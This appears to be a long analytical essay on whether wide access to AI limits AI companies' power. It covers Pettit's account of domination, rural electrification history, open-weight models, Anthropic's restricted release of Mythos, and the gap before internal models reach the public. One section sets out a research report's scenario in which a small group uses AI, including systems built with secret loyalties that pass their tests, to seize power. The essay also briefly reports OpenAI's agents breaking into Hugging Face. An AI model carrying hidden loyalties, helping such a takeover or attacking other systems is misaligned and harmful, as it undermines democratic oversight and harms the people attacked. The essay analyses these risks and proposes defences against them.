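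Having many users also weakens each user's position. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* that a tradesman with a thousand customers is somewhat obliged to all of them but not absolutely dependent on any one. OpenAI, with more than a billion users, is in the same position. A clinic could threaten a tenth of a supplier's income by leaving if it were one of ten equal customers, but no noticeable part of it as one of a billion. All the users together could ruin the company by leaving, but they would have to organise first, and they are mostly strangers who use the product for unrelated reasons.

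### AI that other people use on you

*"Unlimited genius" for all*, The Decoder's reply to *Three Observations*, argued that imbalances of power can persist even when nearly everyone has access to enormous intellectual capacity, because ideas still have to get past political and economic institutions. Brennan and colleagues go further, writing that AI is predominantly "used on us, not by us". They are referring to the software that employers, banks, police forces and government agencies use to make decisions about people, who often can't see the software or contest its results. The tenant who learned the law from ChatGPT may face a landlord whose software has already scored her application using records she has never seen.

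Much of the evidence for this comes from systems that institutions were using before ChatGPT. The people those systems were used on had no comparable tools, so the evidence covers cases where only one side had AI, and OpenAI could reply that wide access corrects this imbalance. The claim that AI is mainly used on people is also hard to defend by counting uses, since so many people now use ChatGPT every week. It is easier to defend as a claim about which uses matter most. A chatbot can explain to someone why a bank refused her a loan and help her write a complaint, but the bank still decides. Brennan and colleagues overreach when they write that AI "consistently fails the average public", and the results from the Nairobi clinics are a good reason to doubt it.

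### Freedom that depends on goodwill

Something might still be wrong even if a company used all this power well, for example if OpenAI never closed an account without good reason, kept its prices low and answered every complaint politely. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known account of why. In *Republicanism* (1997), he wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary, roughly, when the interfering party doesn't have to take account of the interests and opinions of the person affected.

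The definition depends on the capacity to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it. A slave with a kind master may go for years without receiving an unwelcome order. Pettit thinks he is plainly unfree even then, because he lives by his master's permission and has to keep the master in a good mood and watch what he says. If freedom were just the absence of interference, he would count as free for all those years. Laws, by contrast, may interfere with people a good deal without dominating them, if the people can contest and change the laws.

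A software subscription is very different from slavery, and Pettit's definition doesn't obviously cover it. Refusing to sell someone something isn't normally interference. But Pettit does count some refusals as interference, such as when a pharmacist refuses, for no good reason, to sell a medicine that a customer urgently needs. So it matters how much the customer depends on the seller.

Suppose a translator runs her business on a cheap ChatGPT plan. The model is excellent and OpenAI has always treated her well, but it can still change the model, the price or the rules without consulting her, or close her account. In Pettit's sense, OpenAI dominates her to the extent that she depends on it. This may affect her in small ways. For example, she may turn down a legitimate job on a violent novel in case an automatic filter flags her account. Someone who uses the same plan for recipes and birthday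 poems would lose very little if her account were closed, and "domination" is much too strong a word for her position. So the charge applies to many fewer people than use ChatGPT, although the number grows as people build their work around it.

If ten companies sold equally good models at the same price and the translator could move her work between them in an afternoon, OpenAI could still close her account at any time, but it would do her little harm and would mostly just lose a customer. Pettit's theory gives little reason to object to this, and he has argued that markets can be compatible with freedom as he understands it. This is also the best reply to critics who object to dependence as such, since people depend on bakers, banks and phone companies all the time, and hardly anybody feels unfree because they rely on a baker.

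Having ten suppliers wouldn't help the tenant, though, because her landlord is the one who chooses the software, and she can't switch to another supplier. Choosing among ten companies also wouldn't give anyone a say over something that all ten do. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". If the technology is that dangerous, people who have never opened ChatGPT bear the risk along with its heaviest users, and competition may increase the risk by making every company hurry. Many people doubt that AI is so dangerous, but OpenAI can't easily dismiss the claim, because Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

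### What the critics would do instead

Some critics describe the problem without proposing a solution, which is normal for a news comment but leaves few alternatives to OpenAI's proposals. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* gave this as a reason to take the April policy paper seriously. It warned readers to expect self-interest from any technology company, but judged the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything public institutions had produced.

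Brennan and colleagues at AI Now want workers to organise so that they can bargain over how their employers use AI. They also want clear legal bans on the most harmful uses, and they want companies to stop evaluating their own products. These aims are plausible, since unions and legislatures already exist and California passed a transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53, in 2025. Brennan and colleagues also reject the industry's course towards ever larger models and want public-interest innovation that doesn't put AI at the centre. That is harder to imagine in practice, because they would have to win over a public that includes hundreds of millions of people who choose to use these products every week. They might answer that people can like a product and still want rules for the company that makes it, which is roughly what happened with electricity.

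### Who wired rural America

OpenAI often compares AI to electricity. Its infrastructure plan for the United States (OpenAI, 2024) described AI as equally foundational and as "promising similarly distributed access and benefits". At an infrastructure conference in March 2026, Altman said, in these or nearly these words, that he foresaw intelligence becoming a utility that "people buy from us on a meter". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* describes the image as nightmarish. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* gives the rest of the sentence, in which he said people would use it for whatever they wanted.

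Altman and Pachocki's essay opens with a newly wired town of the 1920s, an accurate but incomplete picture of the period. Private companies and town-owned plants wired many places in that decade, and the share of American homes with electricity rose from about a third to about two thirds. But in the mid-1930s, only roughly one farm in ten had electricity from a power line, compared with nine in ten city homes. Companies did not extend lines to most farms because a mile of line might reach only two or three of them, and the companies expected farmers to use too little electricity to pay for it.

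President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money for rural power lines. Private companies showed little interest in reaching most farms, so the agency turned to cooperatives that farmers formed. The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 gave the agency a firm legal basis. The agency could lend the cost of building lines for up to 25 years, at about the interest rate the government itself paid, and had to give preference to public bodies, cooperatives and other non-profit groups. It could also lend money for wiring farmhouses and buying appliances. Each cooperative belonged to its customers, who had one vote each for its board. By the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had electricity.

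Congress had passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act the year before to deal with a different problem, the power of electricity companies over their existing customers. By the early 1930s fewer than twenty holding companies controlled about three quarters of the private industry. A holding company owned a controlling share of a second company, which owned a controlling share of a third, and so on down to the firm that ran the wires. If the people at the top owned half of the first company in a chain of four, and each company owned half of the next, they could control the wires after putting up one sixteenth of the money. Many holding companies then charged the local firms inflated fees for engineering and management, which customers paid through their bills. State regulators could set local prices but had little power over a parent company in another state.

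The 1935 act required these holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, and gave it power over their share issues and their dealings with their own subsidiaries. It also required the commission to cut most of them down to a single connected system. The industry called this provision the "death sentence" and fought it hard. A Senate inquiry found that the industry's agents had sent Congress telegrams signed with the names of people who knew nothing about them. The courts upheld the law, and the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

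The history of electricity in the 1920s counts against the idea that wide use limits a supplier's power. The share of homes with electricity doubled, while control of the industry became far more concentrated. Samuel Insull of Chicago, the most famous of the holding-company magnates, had built his business by cutting prices to win more customers. Wide use may not have caused the concentration, since large systems were cheaper to run and easy credit paid for the takeovers. But millions of new customers did not prevent it, and their bills helped fund it.

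The history also partly supports OpenAI's side. Millions of households gained a great deal from electricity before Congress curbed the holding companies, and few would have chosen to wait for a better-governed industry. Wide use may also have helped bring about the rules, because by 1932 the power companies' conduct mattered to most voters and Roosevelt could campaign on it. But the rules also took the Depression and the collapse of Insull's empire. This fits OpenAI's hopes for iterative deployment, but suggests the public may take a decade or more to respond.

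AI differs from electricity in ways that help each side. A household had one set of wires, while a ChatGPT user can open another company's chatbot in a minute, so the comparison overstates OpenAI's hold on its customers. But a power company sold everyone the same current and did not care what they plugged in, while OpenAI can keep a better model for itself and decides which requests its models refuse.

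OpenAI has also borrowed the idea that people are entitled to electricity. In Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025), OpenAI's policy head argued that access to AI should be a right, from which other rights would flow. The April 2026 paper, which Salvaggio examined, develops the idea by asking governments to treat access to AI as they have treated electricity and the internet, with subsidies if necessary. It then moves directly on to faster construction of energy infrastructure, investment credits and lighter regulation of some equipment. The paper also proposes a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, though Salvaggio worries that this would tie social programmes to the industry's success.

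In most of the United States, the local electric utility must serve anyone in its area who pays, at prices that a public body has approved or that are set in a market the body supervises, and it usually can't cut people off without notice. A right to AI that imposed similar duties on OpenAI would largely answer Pettit's objection, because the translator would no longer depend on the company's goodwill. A right that only helped people pay for AI would bring OpenAI more customers without changing its control over them.

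## Other answers: open weights, restricted release, shared oversight

A legal duty to serve would protect the translator only as long as a government was willing to enforce it. Supporters of open weights want her to have her own copy of the model, which the developer couldn't take back, so she wouldn't need a regulator to protect her access. Others see this loss of control as the problem, and want developers to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the general public. Researchers who study how a small group might use AI to seize power worry more about who can use the strongest systems inside companies and governments, and want several accountable bodies to have access too.

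### Open weights for everyone

In July 2026 a Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, released an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that beat leading American models on some industry benchmarks. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reported that American officials were already considering whether to restrict Chinese models. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property, and that it could sanction them. Officials suspected some Chinese teams of distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Lü's *25 Giants Raise the Open-Source Banner: Why Are OpenAI and Anthropic Silent?* (2026, title translated from Chinese) reported that a Moonshot executive denied this and said K3's gains came from the company's own new architecture.

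On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter to American policymakers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes the text and the signers, who numbered more than 270 by 3 August. Constantin (2026) noted on the first day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

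The signers wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also asked it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and not to treat distillation as theft in itself, since developers use it widely for legitimate purposes. They did not ask any company to publish its own models, so OpenAI could sign without releasing anything, and the letter left room for laws against unlawful copying of closed models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was similarly careful the day before the letter came out. He told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not say outright that he opposed a ban on Chinese ones, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

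The best argument for open weights is that only a downloaded model is outside its supplier's control. The signers wrote that organisations want to know they will not be locked into a single provider.

Relying on a closed model can be a problem in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that this failed because the model's guardrails could not distinguish the company's defence from an attack. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", as Formosa Deportiva reported. Hugging Face earns money from hosting open models and signed the letter, so it is not a neutral witness. But the problem is real, because an attacker's code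 looks much the same whether the person studying it wants to stop the attack or repeat it, and a company under attack has no time to appeal against a refusal. A ban on Chinese models might also have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2.

Many of the signers had commercial reasons to support open models. Lü points out that Nvidia sells the chips people run them on, that Meta's free models make it harder for rivals to charge for subscriptions, and that Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, avoids depending on one closed supplier. Start-ups want cheap models to build on. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups two days before the letter and argued that they needed access to foreign open-weight models to survive. These interests explain who signed, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. Much of the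 internet runs on open-source software that companies helped pay for because it suited them.

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. The signers concede this, writing that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They answer that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models, and that closed models can also be breached or misused without outsiders noticing. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read this as an argument against any impulse in the American government to restrict open models on safety grounds.

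This answer works better for some dangers than for others. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can send every user a fix within days, so giving the same model to attackers and defenders may help the defenders more. If a model helped somebody make a new pathogen, defenders would need a vaccine, which would take months to develop, and people would then have to accept it. The letter's examples come almost entirely from software. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly claims that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That may be true of most models, but there could still be a few that no government would want released publicly.

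Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July that his company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. AI Central remarks that these proposals suited Anthropic's business. Only the testing proposal addresses the objection, because a government can do very little about a danger it finds in an open model after release.

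The other objection is cost. The right to download a large model is worth little to a family practice that can't afford the processors to run it. According to Lü, Kimi K3 is much cheaper to run than the best closed models. But Lü's outlet, Yicai, reported on 19 July that even Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscriptions from individual users because it lacked computing capacity.

Supporters can reply that most people can rent what they need, and several of the letter's signers are in this business. A customer who is unhappy with one host can take the same model, including her own fine-tuned version, to another, while someone who leaves OpenAI has to get used to a different model. This advantage answers much of the worry about cost.

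Open weights do less to limit the power of the developers. People who run Kimi K3 depend on Moonshot to train and publish its successor, and open models usually trail the best closed ones. So open weights mainly give people control over their own copy. They would also be a check on OpenAI if its customers could get something nearly as good elsewhere, or if OpenAI had to publish its best models, which the signers did not ask for.

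### Restricted release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, says that without human help it could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. The same ability would help both engineers trying to repair the software and criminals trying to break into it.

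Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". If everybody got such a model on the same day, an attacker would need to find only one unfixed flaw, while defenders would have to find the flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the beginning of June, when Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations. That number is good evidence that the model could do what Anthropic claimed, but it overstates how much safer the software had become, because a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix.

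Simon Willison, an independent developer who was not among the partners, thought the arrangement reasonable. He wrote that the security risks seemed credible to him and that giving trusted teams extra time was worth making everyone else wait.

Altman disagreed. On the *Core Memory* podcast he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people".

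The charge about marketing has some merit. A company gains a good deal of prestige from a product too powerful to sell, and Anthropic made the decision at its own discretion. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the company's scaling policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also judged that the risk of catastrophe from new biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. Its case therefore rested on cybersecurity, where the partners' results support it. Altman is poorly placed to complain about frightening language. In 2023 he signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and in a 2025 podcast he likened the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, as Platformer reported.

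His point about a smaller group of people is more serious. The first testers reportedly included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, already among the world's most powerful companies. Anthropic chose them, and no other company had a right to be included. The concentration did limited harm here, because everyone who uses Windows benefits when Microsoft repairs a flaw in it, and the terms excluded other uses. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend for a model that gave its users an advantage in finance or political strategy, since the partners would keep the benefit.

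Restricting a release also does not restrict the company that made the model. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour internal review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. People who fear accidents and criminals may find this acceptable, since the staff are few and the company can watch them. The main objection to restricted release as an answer to concentrated power is that the company keeps full use of the model and decides what use everyone else gets.

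A short list of users also makes it easier for a government to step in. American export controls applied to a later version, Mythos 5. The model was unavailable for a time, and then Anthropic restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. People who trust the government more than the company will find this reassuring.

Anthropic never presented the restriction as permanent. It wrote in April that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely and at scale, and it has since made some progress towards this. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2, while the same underlying model is more widely available as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its help in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. On one set of scientific tasks for which Anthropic published results for both, Fable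 scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. If this is typical, people doing ordinary work lose very little, and Altman's charge is weaker than it was in April.

Anthropic still decides which requests are too dangerous to allow, and it treated Hugging Face's as dangerous. In October it expanded a programme that lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions at three levels of access, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). That should help companies that apply before they are attacked. OpenAI also limits who may use its models' strongest cyber capabilities, so the two companies differ less in practice than Altman's remarks suggest.

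### Several holders of the strongest systems

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a very small group, or even one person, who already had the most powerful AI could use it to seize power in an established democracy.

Like Ball's, their argument begins with a ruler's need for other people's cooperation. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, for example, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. AI systems that obeyed only the plotters would not have refused to attack.

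The danger grows if only a few people can use the strongest AI. Davidson and his co-authors expect future systems to surpass human experts in strategic planning, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. Only a few organisations can afford to develop such systems, and one of them may pull far ahead once AI can do most of the research needed to improve AI. Its leaders might then reserve the newest system for themselves, perhaps for respectable reasons such as protecting it from spies. They could run a huge number of copies at once to plan a political campaign, find weaknesses in the law or break into military systems. Few employees would need to know, so few could raise the alarm. Rivals, courts and legislators would have no system of similar ability to help them discover or resist the plan.

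The researchers also describe a danger that could arise even if nobody hid the AI from the public. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into a system, which could then pass its tests, be deployed in an army or ministry, and later act on that person's behalf.

Given these mechanisms, they propose that companies set and enforce rules against misuse by their own staff, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. For example, a legislature's investigators might use the same model as a company's executives to examine what those executives were doing with it. The proposals for governments are to supervise the leading projects more closely, adopt principles for their own use of AI, and buy the systems they rely on most from more than one supplier.

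All this supports OpenAI's premise that having many holders keeps any one of them from dominating, and it counts against a company keeping its best model to itself. It also lends some support to Altman's complaint about Mythos, because Glasswing gave many organisations access to the model but none of them could use it to keep watch on Anthropic.

But the argument gives much less weight to the number of users than OpenAI does. To resist a small group, the other holders need systems close to the best, some authority or strength of their own, and access that the company can't end in the middle of a dispute. OpenAI can cut off ChatGPT's users, and most of them lack authority or strength of their own. Contrary to OpenAI's argument, a company that planted a secret loyalty in its AI would even gain from wide use, because each new customer, especially each government department, would bring the compromised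 system into another institution.

The main objection is that each additional holder is one more party that could misuse a dangerous system or let somebody steal it. If each holder has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the chances are independent, the yearly risk is 1% with one holder, about 10% with ten and about 87% with two hundred. A takeover becomes less likely with more holders, because the plotter needs every other holder to join in or stand aside. If each of the others has an independent, even chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is one in eight with three other holders and about one in 500 with nine.

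The numbers are invented, but they suggest why people with different fears reach different answers. If one careless holder could start a pandemic, it is safer to have very few holders. If the worst outcome is a group that nobody can oppose, the first few additional holders provide most of the protection, and the next million add little except more chances of an accident. That favours sharing the most dangerous systems among a few organisations and releasing less dangerous ones to everyone.

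The calculation also assumes that the holders act independently, which may be the weakest part of the proposal. Ten agencies that all answer to the same president are closer to one holder than to ten. Davidson and his co-authors regard heads of government as possible plotters, so giving the systems to the executive would not address their concern. Courts and legislatures are more independent, but many have few technical staff, and a parliamentary committee can't do much to check power with a model that nobody on it can use. Someone also has to choose the holders, and if the company did, it would probably prefer bodies unlikely to cause it trouble.

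Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI like this, and the scenario depends on AI improving a great deal further. People who expect slower progress can reasonably worry more about prices, jobs and closed accounts. Still, arranging for several bodies to share a system takes time, and a company with exclusive access to a decisive advantage would have little reason to start.

Open weights, restricted release, shared oversight, OpenAI's answer and its critics' answer differ in what they would distribute, who would receive it and what they are mainly meant to prevent.

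| Position | What to spread | To whom | Greatest fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of capable AI at low prices, with some open weights | Everyone | One company or country controlling superintelligence |
| Critics such as Brennan and colleagues | Decisions about what companies build and how institutions use it on people | Workers, legislatures and independent evaluators | Companies that answer to nobody and grow stronger with each user |
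| Open weights for everyone (signers of the July letter) | Weights that people can run and alter | Anyone with the machines, or a choice of hosts | A few closed suppliers on whom everyone depends |
| Restricted release (Anthropic) | Dangerous capabilities in stages | Vetted defenders first, then the public with safeguards | Attackers who get the capabilities before defenders are ready |
| Shared oversight (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) | The strongest systems and supervision of their use | Several independent, accountable bodies | A small group with exclusive access seizing power |

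## How far the public is behind the company's own best models

OpenAI's case for releasing models in steps depends on how long it has its best models before anyone else can use them. For some models, outsiders can work out a minimum for this delay by counting from a date when OpenAI clearly had the model to the date when customers could use it. The full delay is normally longer, because a company has a model for some time before anyone else hears of it.

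### Release dates in 2025 and 2026

| Model | OpenAI had it by | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Around September 2024 (estimate) | February 2025 | About five months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | About four months |
| GPT-5.2 | Early December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | Days |
| Research model in the Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | Never intended for release | No end |
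| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | About four weeks |
| Model behind the mathematics manuscripts | September 2026 | Still unreleased on 6 October 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Shelved | No end |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No earlier date known | 17 November 2026 | Unknown |
| Next internal model after GPT-6.2 | 22 November 2026 | Unreleased at the end of November | Unknown |

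The completed gaps are fairly short, and they seem to have shrunk from four or five months in early 2025 to about four weeks for GPT-6 Astra. This supports OpenAI's argument, but the starting dates are not quite comparable. For GPT-4.5, the date is when training ended, as estimated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. For GPT-6 Astra, it is when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI must have had a working model for some time before then.

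GPT-5.2 has the shortest gap mainly because outsiders heard of it so late. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'* reports that insiders described an urgent push in early December 2025 to respond to Google's Gemini 3, released the month before. So the wait depends partly on what rivals are doing, as well as on when a model is ready and safe.

Several of the models from 2026 never reached the public. Standart's *The Newest Artificial Intelligence Works Wonders* (title translated from Bulgarian) reported that one of them, which OpenAI had built only for research, played a main part in the Hugging Face break-in. Another produced the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. Outside mathematicians could read the results and look for errors, but they could not give the model their own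 problems, something OpenAI's staff had been doing with successive models for more than a year. Some of the rows may describe the same system at different stages, since a company can turn a research model into a product.

How long people wait for a new model also depends on whether they pay. Mynavi News' *OpenAI Announces "Astra" and "Sol", the First of GPT-6.2* (2026, title translated from Japanese) reported that paying subscribers could use GPT-6.2 on the day of the announcement, and that developers could call it through the API. But only about 50 million of more than 900 million weekly users were paying subscribers early in 2026, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI announced no access for free users. It brought GPT-6 to everyone almost five weeks later, on 7 October, though by then the GPT-6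 family also included two cheaper models, Sol and Luna. Even customers who paid for Astra got a version that refused advanced cybersecurity work.

The dates don't show how much better the withheld models were. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published scores for its models in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which allow a rough comparison. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, the measure of text prediction on which OpenAI wants to base its thresholds, and lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki wrote that groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model that scored about 0.76, or about 2.1 tokens.

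According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft tested one of its own models on OpenAI's data, with permission, and got 0.819, which it said was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. On these figures, the mathematics model was about 0.06 better than GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released in July. By comparison, the improvement from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 was 0.08.

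The comparison is crude. Perplexity misses most of what a model gains in the later stages of training, so GPT-5.2 scored hardly better than GPT-4 despite being far more capable. The scores also come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and thezvi mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Still, he reads the chart as showing a further step from GPT-6.2 to the next internal model. If he is right, OpenAI published evidence of a better model only five days after its customers got GPT-6.2.

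Outsiders can't find out when OpenAI finished training a model, which of its staff use it, whether they use it without the safeguards that customers get, or how many other models the company has never mentioned. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a model's early version can be much weaker than the one that goes on sale, in which case part of the delay is the time it takes to finish the product. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that many OpenAI employees use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model, and customers can use Sol too. For everyday work, the staff may have little that a subscriber lacks. It matters more which models the researchers use to build the next one.

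### Why a few weeks could matter

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, before or without releasing it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined the practice in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues. They thought companies might increasingly keep their best models to themselves, because a model that can do AI research may be worth more as a researcher than as a product. They worried that a company might lose control of a system that was helping to build its successors, or keep control and use the faster progress it made possible to gain enormous economic power. In either case the public might notice very late, because it usually learns what AI can do from products.

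The same delay before release could be almost harmless or very important, depending on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose OpenAI produces a new model every twelve weeks and uses each one internally for four weeks before releasing it. If the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one does, OpenAI gains 0.4 extra weeks of progress during each delay that outsiders could not have made. Over a year, with about four models, this comes to less than two weeks. If the new model makes research three times as fast, OpenAI gains eight extra weeks during each delay, or 32 over the year. The calculation assumes that outsiders don't catch up between releases, which is too pessimistic, since they learn from published work and from the products themselves.

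OpenAI thinks its models have begun to speed up AI research. On 6 September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set its priorities. In November OpenAI rated a public model "High" for AI self-improvement for the first time. InfoCity's *OpenAI Presents Its Flagship Models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026, title translated from Russian) describes this category as the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

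The speed-up from automating research looks modest so far. According to press reports of the September announcement, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. A chart in Pachocki's essay shows progress accelerating steeply in 2026, but in a footnote he attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation. This is fairly persuasive, because a company that can automate its own research is attractive to investors, which gave him a good reason to credit automation with more. He added that AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

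He also warned that this might change suddenly. In mathematics, results started arriving one after another once OpenAI switched to a better model, and he thinks research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, could see "a similar avalanche" as soon as 2027. He acknowledged that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, so ideas alone may not be enough. But if he is right, four weeks, which made little difference in 2026, might matter a great deal in 2027, and nobody outside the company would know at first that anything had changed.

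The rating for GPT-6.2 Astra also counts in OpenAI's favour, because a university or a small company can now pay to use a model that OpenAI considers a significant help in AI research. But ideas from the model will be of limited use without the chips to test them, and OpenAI has many more chips than almost anybody else.

### Computing for users and for researchers

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. This computing capacity was about 17 times what OpenAI used two years earlier, and it drew 1.9 gigawatts of power, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and development, including training, and the rest to serve users.

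The division has changed from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development and about $2 billion to serve users, so research had roughly 70%. The estimate relies on documents OpenAI prepared for investors before the year ended, and on a guess about how the company spreads some of its costs over time. Research's share fell to about half in 2025, probably because of demand. More people used OpenAI's products than it had expected, so it had to buy expensive extra capacity at short notice.

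OpenAI seems to want the research share to rise again. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reported that OpenAI projected internally that it would spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, almost $440 billion of it, or about two thirds, on training. It planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, which is around 64% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI estimates it committed to computing that year. The $32 billion and $50 billion figures may not cover the same costs, and OpenAI made the plan before it paused much of its training in the autumn.

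The company's accounts for 2025 show $19.2 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue, which includes the cost of answering users' questions. The difference in computing costs is smaller than the difference between these figures, because the research figure includes salaries. About $10.6 billion of the research spending went to Microsoft, probably in large part for computing.

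These totals can be used to estimate the computing per user and per researcher. Suppose that OpenAI had 1.74 million chips at the end of 2025, half for users and half for research, that 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, and that 2,000 of its employees did research. The last number is a guess, and the table shows how the estimate changes if it is wrong.

| Assumptions | Per weekly user | Per researcher | Ratio |
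|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 researchers, even split | 10 minutes of one chip per week | 436 chips all week | 450,000 to 1 |
| 5,000 researchers, even split | 10 minutes of one chip per week | 174 chips all week | 180,000 to 1 |
| 2,000 researchers, two thirds for research | 6.5 minutes of one chip per week | 581 chips all week | 900,000 to 1 |
| 2,000 researchers, even split, counting only 1% of research computing | 10 minutes of one chip per week | 4.4 chips all week | 4,500 to 1 |

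If computing is split evenly between users and researchers, the number of chips cancels out, and the ratio of computing per researcher to computing per user is the number of users divided by the number of researchers. Building more data centres gives everybody more computing but doesn't change this ratio. To lower it, OpenAI would have to give users a larger share, but it projects that their share will shrink.

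The ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in power between one user and one researcher. Most research computing goes to experiments and training rather than to helping individual employees, and users benefit from it when the next model arrives. The last row therefore assumes that only 1% of research computing runs models as assistants for the staff. Some customers also buy far more than the average ten minutes a week. Any developer can pay $40 for a million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra's output, so a company with a large budget can get as much help from the model as an OpenAI researcher does.

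Customers cannot buy most of what OpenAI's research computing produces. In 2024 only about 10% of that computing went to the final training runs of models the company released, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest went to basic research and experiments, including many that presumably failed. A rival who knew which experiments had worked could copy the results for a fraction of the cost, so OpenAI has a strong reason to keep that knowledge private. Subscribers can use the resulting model, but they cannot learn from it how to build a better one.

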